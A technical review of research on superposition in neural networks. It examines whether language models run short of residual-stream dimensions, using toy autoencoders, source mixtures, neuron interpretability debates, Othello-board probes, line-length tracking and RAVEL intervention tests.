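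The transition comes from comparing two costs. Let E be the average number of active features, and let v̄ and σ² be the mean and variance of an active feature's value. Leaving a feature out costs about (E/n)(v̄² + σ²), whatever the width. Including it exposes it to interference, which costs about

(2σ²E²/(mn)) × ln(n/E)

when all the features are represented. This second cost falls as the width m increases. The two become comparable at a width of order E ln(n/E), which is also the order of width that sparse decoders need. With the values in these experiments, the formula puts the transition at about 265 dimensions.

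The estimate depends far more on the number of active features than on the total number. Doubling the total to 20,000 while keeping 50 active raises the estimate from 265 to 300, whereas doubling the active features to 100 while keeping the total at 10,000 raises it to about 460. The approximation behind these estimates requires many active features and a much larger total, but trained networks followed the predicted trend.

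The same analysis shows that exact orthogonality is never the best solution for sparse, independent features that outnumber the dimensions. Suppose a network stores m features orthogonally and ignores the rest. It can add one more feature by pointing it opposite an existing one. The gain is proportional to p, the probability that the added feature is active, while the loss is proportional to p², the probability that both features are active. With the values used here and 50 of 10,000 features active, the gain is about 200 times the loss.

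When Guo and colleagues made some features more common than others, the narrow networks tended to represent the common ones first and gave them a larger share of the dimensions. The width needed to represent all the features increased, but the loss fell.

The study does not establish a similar rule for factors, under which a narrow language model would drop rare factors, let moderately rare ones overlap and give common ones more room. Its features are single directions, nearly all of them independent, and it treats correlation only in the special case where every pair of features is related in the same way. The theory does not cover groups of features that form a factor.

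Evidence from small networks trained on algorithmic tasks also supports the importance of sparsity, and suggests that narrowness alone may not produce superposition. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimated how many features a network uses from the activity of a sparse autoencoder trained on the network's activations. In these small networks, the estimate did not exceed the number of neurons, even when the researchers compressed the networks. They think the likely reason is that the inputs are not sparse.

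### Text from one of several sources

Autoencoders show how static features share dimensions, but a language model must also infer what kind of text it is processing. Ray, Riechers and Shai treat training data as a mixture of sources, where each sequence comes from a single hidden source chosen at the start.

For two sources, let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each is active, and let η₁ and η₂ be the beliefs about their hidden states, each calculated as if its source were the active one. The full belief is the list

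η = [q₁η₁, q₂η₂].

Since the process never moves from one source to the other, the matrix of each token x has two separate blocks, T₁⁽ˣ⁾ and T₂⁽ˣ⁾, with zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by it updates each part alone and gives [q₁η₁T₁⁽ˣ⁾, q₂η₂T₂⁽ˣ⁾]. Let ℓ₁ = η₁T₁⁽ˣ⁾**1** be the probability that the first source gives to x, and define ℓ₂ in the same way. Dividing by the total, q₁ℓ₁ + q₂ℓ₂, gives a new belief of the same form, with

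η₁′ = η₁T₁⁽ˣ⁾/ℓ₁ and q₁′ = q₁ℓ₁/(q₁ℓ₁ + q₂ℓ₂).

Each source's belief follows its own Bayesian update, and the sources affect each other only through the probabilities q₁ and q₂.

Suppose the first source is the two-state process used earlier, which never emits two 0s in a row, and the second is a fair coin that emits 0s and 1s. If both sources are equally likely and the two-state process is equally likely to be in either state, the belief starts at [1/4, 1/4, 1/2]. After a 1, it becomes [1/5, 2/5, 2/5]. The two-state process now has probability 3/5, and the belief within it is [1/3, 2/3], the same as when it was the only source. If the next symbol is 0, the belief becomes [1/2, 0, 1/2]. A second 0 rules out the two-state process, so its whole block of the vector becomes zero and the belief is [0, 0, 1].

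When factors run side by side, the number of joint states is the product of their state counts, so a factored code saves dimensions. In a mixture of sources, the full belief covers only the sum of the sources' state counts. Ten three-state sources have 30 states in total, so the full belief needs 29 dimensions, and there is no larger joint code for a factored code to replace.

### The two-source experiment

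Ray and colleagues tested this theory on the mixture of two Mess3 processes described earlier, with a four-layer transformer and sequences of 127 tokens. A linear map from the residual stream after the third layer recovered the five-dimensional belief with an R² of about 0.985.

The representation contains more information than predicting the next token requires. There are only three tokens, so the probabilities for the next one vary in two dimensions. The other dimensions distinguish contexts that lead to different predictions further ahead. What the output layer requires could account for most of the dimensions that the last layer used in the five-factor networks, but it cannot account for five dimensions here.

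Each source's triangle of beliefs also grew and shrank with the evidence, as the theory predicts. The triangles form a cone when stacked by size. When the researchers kept only contexts in which one source was clearly active, the other source's cone collapsed and the activations filled fewer dimensions.

Ray and colleagues point out that a network could instead keep a full-sized triangle for each source and record the source probabilities separately, which also takes five dimensions. The choice matters for superposition because full-sized triangles would keep interfering after the context had ruled out their source, while scaled ones shrink toward zero. Converting the full-sized code into the scaled one requires multiplying beliefs by source probabilities, which a linear map can't do exactly, so the high R² favours the scaled code.

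### Dense inside, sparse outside

On this basis, Ray and colleagues revise the assumption behind sparse autoencoders that an activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set. They propose that it is instead a sum of points in a few subspaces, which they call "sparse dense subspaces". Work on multidimensional features in language models had already suggested similar sums. The new part is that Ray and colleagues derive the subspaces, and their changing size, from the prediction task.

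The proposal would reconcile the two accounts if sources that are never active together shared dimensions while the factors inside each source stayed orthogonal. The experiment tested neither condition. Two sources need only five dimensions, and each of the transformer's four attention heads had 32, so the sources did not have to share any. Each source was also a single process with no factors inside it. The regression does not show the angle between the two sources' subspaces.

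A source's three state probabilities are never negative and occur together, like a linked set of three features in the autoencoder. Earlier results suggest that two sources could share three dimensions instead of taking up five if they pointed in opposite directions, as in the octahedron. A ReLU could then recover the active source correctly once the other had faded.

At the beginning of the text, while both sources are still plausible, their contributions partly cancel, and the network loses information it needs to identify the source. This stage can last a long time. If two coins land heads 60% and 40% of the time, it typically takes about 37 tosses for the odds in favour of the right one to reach 20 to 1. Two tosses are usually enough if the figures are 90% and 10%. Sharing should therefore do the least harm between sources that are easy to tell apart, such as two languages with different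 alphabets, and the most between sources that resemble each other.

Ray and colleagues expect some real sources to share most of their structure, some to share almost none, and many to fall in between. This complicates the prediction further, because a network could represent the structure two sources share once and use it for both, and their subspaces would then overlap even with plenty of width. Measuring overlap alone would not distinguish this from superposition.

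Adding sources is a practical way to create a shortage of dimensions, because extra sources can all use the same three tokens, while extra factors multiply the size of the vocabulary. Fifty three-state sources need 149 dimensions, so a transformer with a width of 64 could not represent the full belief without loss. Researchers could train one such network on plain sequences and another on sequences whose first token names the source. In the second network, two sources would never be in use together, even at the start. If sources need orthogonal subspaces only when they are in use together, the subspaces should overlap more in the second network than in the first.

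Mixtures cover only one kind of rare use, in which exactly one source is active. Ordinary text may also contain many independent factors that come and go separately, several at a time. The autoencoder experiments include such features but give them no hidden state to track, while the five-factor experiments use factors that have hidden states but are always active. The missing experiment is to train a transformer on many independent factors, each with its own hidden state and only occasionally active, in a residual stream too narrow to hold them all orthogonally.

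## Whether trained language models run short of dimensions

Researchers can't yet count the factors a language model tracks. To judge whether it runs short of dimensions, they have instead compared the width of its residual stream with counts of other things, mainly tokens and neurons.

### Tokens and dimensions

Meta's open model Llama 2 7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each with its own starting vector in a residual stream of width 4,096, so the vectors can't all be orthogonal. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared the starting vectors of dozens of open models. In one group, which includes most of the wider models, the cosines between tokens cluster around zero, with a longer positive tail for related tokens such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats".

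These tokens are in superposition, but this doesn't show that the model lacks room for factors. Each position holds exactly one token, so the current token is a single factor with 32,000 states, and all the overlap is within that factor. A linear code would need 31,999 dimensions to represent every possible belief about the current token. The model needs far fewer because the input specifies the token exactly.

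The tokens may also have simpler parts, as they did in Shai and colleagues' five-factor network. Its vocabulary was more than three times its width, but its token vectors left about a hundred dimensions free.

Guha's other group consists mostly of smaller models that use the same matrix to embed tokens and to predict them. Their average cosines are typically between 0.1 and 0.9, which Guha takes as a sign that the tokens are not in superposition. However, a large component shared by all the vectors would produce the same averages, and the vectors might be nearly orthogonal after subtracting it.

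Guha also estimates how many directions a model has room for. Guha sets a threshold for acceptable overlap at two standard deviations above the average cosine between tokens, which is 0.0645 for Llama 2 7B, then optimises sets of vectors to be as far apart as possible and fits a formula to the results. According to the formula, about 40 million directions could fit with all their cosines below the threshold. The model's input and output vectors for tokens would use only 64,000 of them.

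This figure is a long extrapolation. The most crowded sets Guha optimised had 250 vectors per dimension, while 40 million directions would mean nearly 10,000 per dimension. The formula is also very sensitive to the threshold. At a width of 8,192, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.09 multiplies the estimate by more than 800,000.

Llama's trained tokens are less orthogonal than random vectors if we set the threshold for both in the same way. The threshold is 0.0645 for the tokens and about 0.03, half as much, for random vectors. Guha argues that training packs tokens much more efficiently than chance, because only about 277 random vectors would stay below 0.0645. But that count requires every pair of random vectors to stay below the threshold, whereas many pairs of Llama tokens exceed it.

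Guha notes that a model with room for 40 million directions has not necessarily learned 40 million features. The number of features active at once sets a tighter limit. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 100 equally strong active features add an error of about 16% of the signal to each reading, and 4,000 add an error about as large as the signal itself.

### Overlap, width and loss

If a model had dimensions to spare, making it wider should eventually stop reducing its loss. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how width affects the loss, starting with the autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues introduced. They made some features more common than others and used weight decay to control how many features the network stored.

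With strong weight decay, the network stored only the most common features, and most of the loss came from those it left out. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, this loss falls with the width m roughly as 1/m^(α−1), which is very slow when α is close to 1. When the researchers instead pushed every feature's vector towards length one, the network stored all the features, and the loss came from interference and fell roughly as 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions.

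Liu and colleagues next examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction to be the vector the output layer uses to compute its logit. The average squared cosine between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04). Since token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1, the loss should have fallen much more slowly if the models stored only common tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that language models are strongly superposed.

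The overlap measurement only weakly supports this conclusion, because random vectors also have an average squared cosine of 1/m. For GPT-2's 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions, the lowest possible average is 0.00128, and the random average is 0.00130. The measurement shows that the output vectors don't bunch together, but an untrained output layer would give the same result.

The loss is more relevant to whether models run short of dimensions, but wider models also have more layers and more parameters. In the Chinchilla models, which DeepMind trained to study scaling, the number of parameters grows as m^2.52, where m is the width. The loss falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and so with width to the power 0.88. Any theory that explains the 0.35 would also predict an exponent close to 1 for width, whether or not it involved overlap.

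Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss comes from processing in the layers, and suggest that this part shrinks at a similar rate because designers increase depth and width together. Training models that differ only in width would separate the two effects. If added width kept lowering the loss long after other changes had stopped helping, that would be evidence that the models lack spare dimensions, because a model with a separate subspace for every factor should gain little from more width.

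### The dispute over neurons

The original argument for superposition relied heavily on neurons that respond to unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that much of the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of it.

The best-known examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In another, a car detector seemed to spread its signal across several dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found this circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car signal there for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons.

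Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data. In the last layer, the share of easily interpretable neurons rose from almost none to at least 99%. Versions spanning a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for different kinds of car. So a network short of neurons may merge related concepts instead of packing unrelated ones together. Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder similarly collapsed linked pairs of features into single directions.

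Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity in language models to neurons that extend an existing role to related cases during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. These percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the audit includes.

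A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more detailed tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model sends each token through a few of its many small multi-layer perceptrons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role in the model's computation or one clearly dominant role.

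The researchers then used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron does. A second model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time. This test was lenient because the comparison passages were random text, mostly unrelated to the neuron. In a harder test, the researchers switched neurons off and substituted activations simulated from the descriptions, which undid 73% of the restorable damage.

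The sparsity result comes from one model. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), tested 23 open models with the same limit of a 2.9% rise in loss. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The reply also points out that Tigges and colleagues did not apply their method to one expert, which processes every token. When that expert is counted, their method kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

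Other studies support the broader case for neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reports that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as the learned features of sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires for both a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the token "John". Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

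### From neurons to the residual stream

Nearly all of this evidence concerns hidden units of multi-layer perceptrons, where a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream has no such preferred axes, so a model could have a separate neuron for every feature and still represent those features along overlapping directions in the stream.

Neurons that each represent one thing may even imply crowding in the residual stream, because each neuron writes to the stream along its own direction. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons and a stream width of 5,376, or roughly 250 neurons per dimension. If each neuron represents something different, most of their output directions have to overlap.

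This count probably overstates how many dimensions the model needs. The 286,000 neurons that matter for a typical token can't all pass on independent values, since no practical decoder could recover that many from 5,376 numbers. Many presumably write similar outputs or combine into fewer quantities. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers could contribute to the same quantity. Crowding also builds up gradually, since each layer accounts on average for about 4,600 of the 286,000 neurons, fewer than the number of dimensions.

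Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, predicts this split, expecting the residual stream but not the neurons to store extra features along nearly orthogonal directions. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Another is that the residual stream needs compression more, because all layers share it, while each layer has its own neurons, usually several times as many as the stream has dimensions.

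Theory gives some support for treating storage and computation differently. Shi and colleagues describe a result that, for certain families of logical tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers. Storing many features in the stream may therefore be practical even where computing them with shared neurons is not.

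A well-known toy network that seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons also turned out to be a poor example of computing with shared neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traces the network's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs in the training targets. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the mixing.

Linsefors's most direct evidence comes from a method described in Goodfire's *interpreting lm parameters*. The method aims to split a model's weights into simple parts that each do a small piece of the computation, with only a few needed on any input. It found fewer active parts in the multi-layer perceptrons than there were neurons, so the model had no need to share neurons. The evidence is weaker if the method misses rare parts.

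The prediction about the residual stream is less well supported than the one about neurons. Linsefors limits it to models close to full capacity and says that a large enough network would not need compression. Because the argument starts from a shortage of dimensions, it can't be evidence that trained models have one.

### How much factoring saves

Shai and colleagues respond to the worry about width by arguing that limited width will push large models to factor what they learn. Llama 2 7B has a width of 4,096, which is enough for only seven three-state factors in a joint code but 2,048 in a factored code.

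But even the factored code can be too large. In chess, for example, each of the 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, so it has 13 possible states and takes 12 dimensions. If the moves determine the position with certainty, a model following the game loses nothing by storing the squares separately, but the board still needs 64 × 12 = 768 dimensions, the entire width of the smallest GPT-2 model. A joint code would need far more dimensions, but the factored one already leaves none for the language of the text or anything else.

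Factoring also doesn't reduce the number of dimensions that a single large factor needs. A model would need 9,999 dimensions to represent every possible belief about which of 10,000 people a passage is about. It could use fewer if only a few people were plausible candidates at a time, but the directions for different people would then overlap.

Most factors are irrelevant to any given text, which reduces the demand on any one vector. A transformer also keeps a separate residual stream at every token position, and attention can fetch information from earlier positions as needed, so the facts about fifty characters in a novel don't all have to be in the vector for the current word. Any shortage therefore depends on how many factors one position has to hold at once, which neither a vocabulary count nor a neuron count measures.

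## Probes and interventions on trained models

Researchers can test for factored codes more directly than by counting tokens or neurons. They can choose a few quantities that a trained model tracks, find the subspace for each, and check how much the subspaces overlap and whether changing one quantity disturbs the others. Parts of this have been done for the squares of a game board, the length of a line of text, days of the week and facts about cities. How much each study shows about factored codes depends on whether its quantities are independent, whether the model is wide enough to give them orthogonal subspaces, and whether anyone compared the overlap with what chance would produce.

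### What a probe can show

Two dimensions are enough to show how far Garg and colleagues' probe vectors can differ from the representation vectors that a network writes. Suppose a network stores two independent numbers, a and b, in a two-dimensional stream. It writes a along u = (1, 0) and b along v = (1, 1), so the vector is

h = au + bv = (a + b, b).

The network writes a along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, so h = (a + b, b). The probe p = (1, −1) reads a, because p·h = (a + b) − b = a, and the probe q = (0, 1) reads b. Both have an R² of 1. But the probes are 135 degrees apart, and neither points along the writing direction of the number it reads.

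Extra width further weakens the connection between the angle separating the probes and the angle separating the writing directions. If the stream has a third coordinate that is always zero, p can become (1, −1, 1) and q (0, 1, 1) without changing any reading. The probes are then orthogonal, even though the writing directions are still 45 degrees apart.

The difference matters when a researcher edits the vector. In the two-dimensional version, adding u raises a by 1 and leaves b unchanged, while adding p raises a by 2 and lowers b by 1. An edit along a probe direction can therefore change another factor even when a different edit would change only the intended one.

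If a and b are independent, averaging the vectors of many inputs that share a value of a recovers the direction along which the network writes a, because b averages out. If they are correlated, the average also shifts along v, the direction for b. A probe can also succeed for a property that the network doesn't represent separately, if that property depends on one that it does represent. For example, a probe for a city's continent could read its country. Shi and colleagues require an intervention for the strongest claims about a feature.

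### The choice of inner product

All these angles are computed with the ordinary dot product, but a model's predictions do not fully determine which inner product to use. The output layer uses only the dot products between the final vector λ and each token's output vector γ. Suppose we replace every γ with A(γ − γ₀) and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, where A is an invertible matrix and γ₀ is a constant vector. All the logits shift by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same, but the angles generally change.

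In the two-number example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y, y) turns u into (1, 0) and v into (0, 1), which are orthogonal. Any linearly independent subspaces are orthogonal to each other under some inner product.

Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a "causal inner product", under which concepts that can vary freely of each other, such as a word's language and its gender, are orthogonal. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates the proposal. Concretely, the inner product of vectors x and y is xᵀC⁻¹y, where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors across the vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a change of coordinates like the one above, after which ordinary angles apply. Because the vocabulary fixes C, researchers can't adjust it to suit a particular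 pair of concepts. They can therefore test whether separable concepts are orthogonal under it, whereas an inner product fitted to the factors themselves would guarantee that they were.

Changing the inner product can't make up for a shortage of dimensions, since at most D directions can be mutually orthogonal under any inner product. It only affects whether factors that fit count as orthogonal or merely as linearly independent. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the idea that models represent concepts linearly covers several hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. Orthogonality between factors is meaningful if we treat representations as the same only when a rotation connects them, but not if we allow any invertible linear map.

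The ordinary dot product has some special status inside a transformer. The normalisation step before each layer divides the vector by its ordinary length, so stretching the stream in one direction would change the model's behaviour even if later weights undid the stretch. But each attention head compares vectors through its own weight matrices, which can make the angles between them very different from those in the stream.

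### The squares of an Othello board

OthelloGPT, a transformer with eight layers and a width of 512, was one of the first models in which probes found a representation of a world with parts. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million transcripts of Othello games, and it learned to predict legal moves without seeing a board. A year later, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes could read the state of all 64 squares if occupied squares were labeled "current player" or "opponent" instead of "black" or "white".

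Sixty squares have three possible states, and the four central ones are never empty, so giving each square its own orthogonal subspace would take 60 × 2 + 4 = 124 dimensions. These would fit easily, and as with chess, storing the squares separately would lose nothing. But the squares are far from statistically independent, because a single move can flip whole lines of pieces and neighbouring squares tend to be filled together.

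*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the model keeps a second copy of the board. Probes after layer 5 read the squares with 99.4% accuracy. The researchers then removed the two directions that a square's probe used and trained a new probe on the rest of the activation. The new probe scored only 33%, which they take as proof that the representation is unique. But always guessing a square's most common state should usually do better than 33%, so unless the researchers gave the three states equal weight, the retraining may have gone wrong.

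Ordinary probing produces 192 separate directions, one for each combination of square and state. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe for structure that these directions share. The probe learns a vector rₛ for each square, a vector f꜀ for each state and a linear map that turns the activation into a matrix B. The score for state c on square s is rₛᵀBf꜀. Each rₛ has 52 numbers and each f꜀ has two, so B has only 104 entries, yet the probe was still 99% accurate. An unstructured compression of the 192 directions needed 120 dimensions to reach 99%, and reached only 85% with 80.

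Since 104 is less than 124, the squares appear to share dimensions, and Lee and colleagues describe the compressed code as superposition. But the compression may come from the probe rather than the model. They built synthetic activations by adding one random vector for each square and its state. The 512 dimensions were more than enough for these vectors, and a probe of the same type still reached 99%. The probe only has to pick the right state out of three, so it can tolerate some interference.

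The synthetic activations are a more useful baseline for how the squares are arranged. About 60% of the nearest neighbours of a square's vector belonged to adjacent squares on the board, far more than in the baseline. The row and column distances between squares accounted for 54% of the variance in the cosines between their vectors, compared with 24% for the synthetic activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that projecting the directions of ordinary linear probes onto two dimensions roughly reproduces the board's grid. This fits Prieto and colleagues' finding that correlated features had similar directions in autoencoders. However, these vectors come from probes, so they describe how to read the squares. Lee and colleagues did not compare the overlap of the subspaces in which the model writes the squares with the 0.004 expected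 for random planes in 512 dimensions.

Lee and colleagues also edited the model's internal representation of the board. They changed one or more squares and checked whether the moves the model then predicted as legal matched the rules for the altered board. They found almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. The test was lenient because they applied the edit at every layer and tried ten strengths for each change on every test position.

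One version of the edit uses the pseudo-inverse of the linear map to convert the desired change in B into a change in the activation. In the two-number example, the pseudo-inverse of the two probes recovers u and v exactly, so clean edits of this kind require linear independence but not orthogonality. The other version adds probe directions to the activation. Its success suggests that the directions for different squares mostly have little overlap, but random directions in 512 dimensions would too. Lee and colleagues do not claim that the model has separate subspaces for squares and colours.

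### Counting the characters in a line

A model reading text with a fixed line width has to predict where each line ends, although it receives tokens rather than characters. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model tracks the number of characters in the current line and the width of earlier lines, estimates how many characters remain, and compares that number with the length of the next word.

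The model's average activations for each character count from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of the variance of these averages. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a probe's high accuracy does not establish that the model stores the count along a single direction.

A curve in a few dimensions keeps the vectors for the 150 counts at similar lengths while separating adjacent counts. Giving each count its own orthogonal direction would waste dimensions, and placing them all along one line would either leave adjacent counts too close together or make the vectors for high counts very long.

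Packing the curve into so few dimensions produces a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. The vectors for adjacent counts are similar, but as the gap between counts grows, the cosine between their vectors becomes negative and then positive again. The researchers reproduced the pattern by projecting 150 vectors arranged in a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, into the best five dimensions. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its closest neighbours and repelled the rest. This superposition within one factor does little harm because only one count is correct at a time, and the softmax in the attention heads suppresses the weaker false matches.

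The model uses attention to compare the count with the line width. It stores the width at newline tokens, and certain heads attend to those tokens from the current token. In the residual stream, the probes for count and width are only loosely aligned, with a maximum cosine of about 0.25. After multiplication by the weights of one of these heads, the best-matching probes have a cosine of about 1, and each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern. The two curves can therefore look weakly related or nearly identical, depending on the inner product used to compare them. Their partial overlap in the stream need not cause interference, because the model stores the two quantities at different token positions.

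A single head of this type can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model adds the outputs of several heads with different offsets. Each output is almost one-dimensional, but their sum traces a two-dimensional curve that separates all the relevant values.

To predict a line break, a model needs the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word in the same vector. Gurnee and colleagues found that, about 90% of the way through the network, these two quantities occupy nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. On real data, scores based on this boundary ranked a random line break above a random non-break 91% of the time.

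This is the closest match to the factored prediction in a large production model. The two quantities are nearly independent, because the next word depends mainly on the meaning of the text rather than on where the line ends. The model uses them together, and they need only a few dimensions. But the researchers judged the orthogonality from projections of the averages and did not compare it with chance. Anthropic has not published the model's width, but in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, random planes would overlap by only 0.0005 on average.

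The model could also decide whether to break the line without representing remaining space and word length orthogonally. If the two quantities pushed the vector in opposite directions along a single dimension, its position on that dimension would give the difference between them. That would be enough for the decision, but later layers could not read the two quantities separately, as they can with the orthogonal arrangement.

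Interventions confirmed that the model uses the character count. One prompt stopped 42 characters into a 50-character line, just before the word "aluminum". Replacing the count's component in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also deleted the subspace and, for comparison, random subspaces of the same size. Deleting the count's subspace raised the loss sharply only where the next token was a newline, so the side effects were small.

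Gurnee and colleagues warn that a subspace found this way could also hold other features in superposition. They consider this less likely here because the character count is active at almost every token. That reasoning applies to text with fixed-width lines. In other text, the same dimensions could be used for something else, and an experiment on fixed-width text would not reveal it.

### Telling one factor from several

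A representation that takes up several dimensions could encode a single factor or several. Engels and colleagues propose a statistical test to distinguish these cases. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise, it is irreducible. Their example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of places, and their example of parts that are never active together, which they call a mixture, is the breed of a dog.

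Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers use two scores. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that can be brought within a narrow band around zero by projecting them onto a single direction and shifting the result. An irreducible feature should score high on the separability index and low on the mixture index. In GPT-2, the researchers tested 1,000 groups of directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. The circles for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

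Irreducible features differ somewhat from factors. An Othello square whose state is known counts as a mixture and splits into separate features, while a belief that moves within its triangle generally does not split. The definition also allows only rotations, so it assumes the ordinary dot product. The independent numbers a and b in the two-number example have writing directions 45 degrees apart, and no rotation separates them unless they are Gaussian. The test would usually classify them as one irreducible feature, so it can't reveal independent factors that overlap.

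The method puts directions with a cosine above a threshold in the same group. This guarantees small cosines between directions in different groups, so the low overlap between the groups is not a discovery. Engels and colleagues call their evidence for a superposition of irreducible features preliminary, and they are unsure why they found so few interpretable ones.

The researchers also tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. Moving the starting day to another point on the circle in early layers changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. The researchers set the rest of the activation at that token to its average, so the result shows that the circle is enough to convey the day, but not whether one can change the day without disturbing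 anything else. GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing, so finding a circle does not show that a model can compute with it.

### Word meanings and spellings

A word's meaning and spelling are largely independent, since "boat" and "coat" look alike but mean different things. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) looked for the parts of Llama 2 7B's activations that carry each. They started from attention heads that copy the exact tokens of earlier words and heads that copy their meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) identified the second type.

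Each head produces its output by applying a matrix to the activation at the position it copies from. Feucht and colleagues summed the matrices of 80 meaning-copying heads to make a "concept lens", and did the same with token-copying heads to make a "token lens". They tested both on word arithmetic, such as whether Athens − Greece + China lands nearest to Beijing. With the concept lens, the nearest word was correct 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the raw activations. The token lens worked better for many changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. The arithmetic could turn a singular noun into a plural with either lens, so meaning and spelling are not completely separate here.

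The researchers attribute the poor results with raw activations to interference from irrelevant information. This interference differs from the kind that superposition causes. The distance between two raw vectors includes their differences in spelling, topic and everything else, so irrelevant information can change which word is nearest even if the subspaces are exactly orthogonal.

The full lenses use every dimension, but the arithmetic worked about as well with each lens reduced to 256 dimensions. Two subspaces of that size could easily be orthogonal in a width of 4,096. The paper does not report an angle between them, so it is unclear whether they overlap by more or less than 0.0625, the average for random subspaces of that size. The study supports separate routes for meaning and spelling but does not show whether they are orthogonal.

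### Changing one factor and checking the others

A common intervention replaces one component of the activation, as belief patching does, but takes the new component from another input. If the factors are orthogonal, this changes only one of them.

Swaps are less reliable when factors overlap. In the two-number example, let the other input have the values a′ and b′. Swapping the component along u leaves b unchanged but turns a into a′ + b′ − b. Swapping the component along p sets a to a′ but shifts b by half the change in a, in the opposite direction. No swap along a single direction in this plane sets a to a′ and leaves b unchanged for every pair of inputs, though swapping along u does so when b is zero in both.

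A test of separability therefore has to score both the intended change and the side effects. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built such a test from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For example, they take part of the activation for "Tokyo" and insert it into a prompt about Paris. If the edit targets the continent, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that its people speak French. The Cause score is the share of edits that change the targeted attribute as intended. The Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, and the overall score is the average of the two.

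The researchers tested Llama 2 7B on prompts that it normally answers correctly. They averaged two scores for each method: Cause, which measures whether an edit makes the intended change, and Iso, which measures whether it avoids unwanted changes. An edit that did nothing would average about 50%, with a Cause score near zero and an Iso score near 100%. Replacing the whole activation at the last token of the name averaged about 40%. The best method learned a subspace from examples of both the intended changes and the changes to avoid. It averaged 60% on new entities and 66% on new prompts, only modestly better than doing nothing.

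Larger subspaces generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score. Separation improved with depth. For a city's country, the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16.

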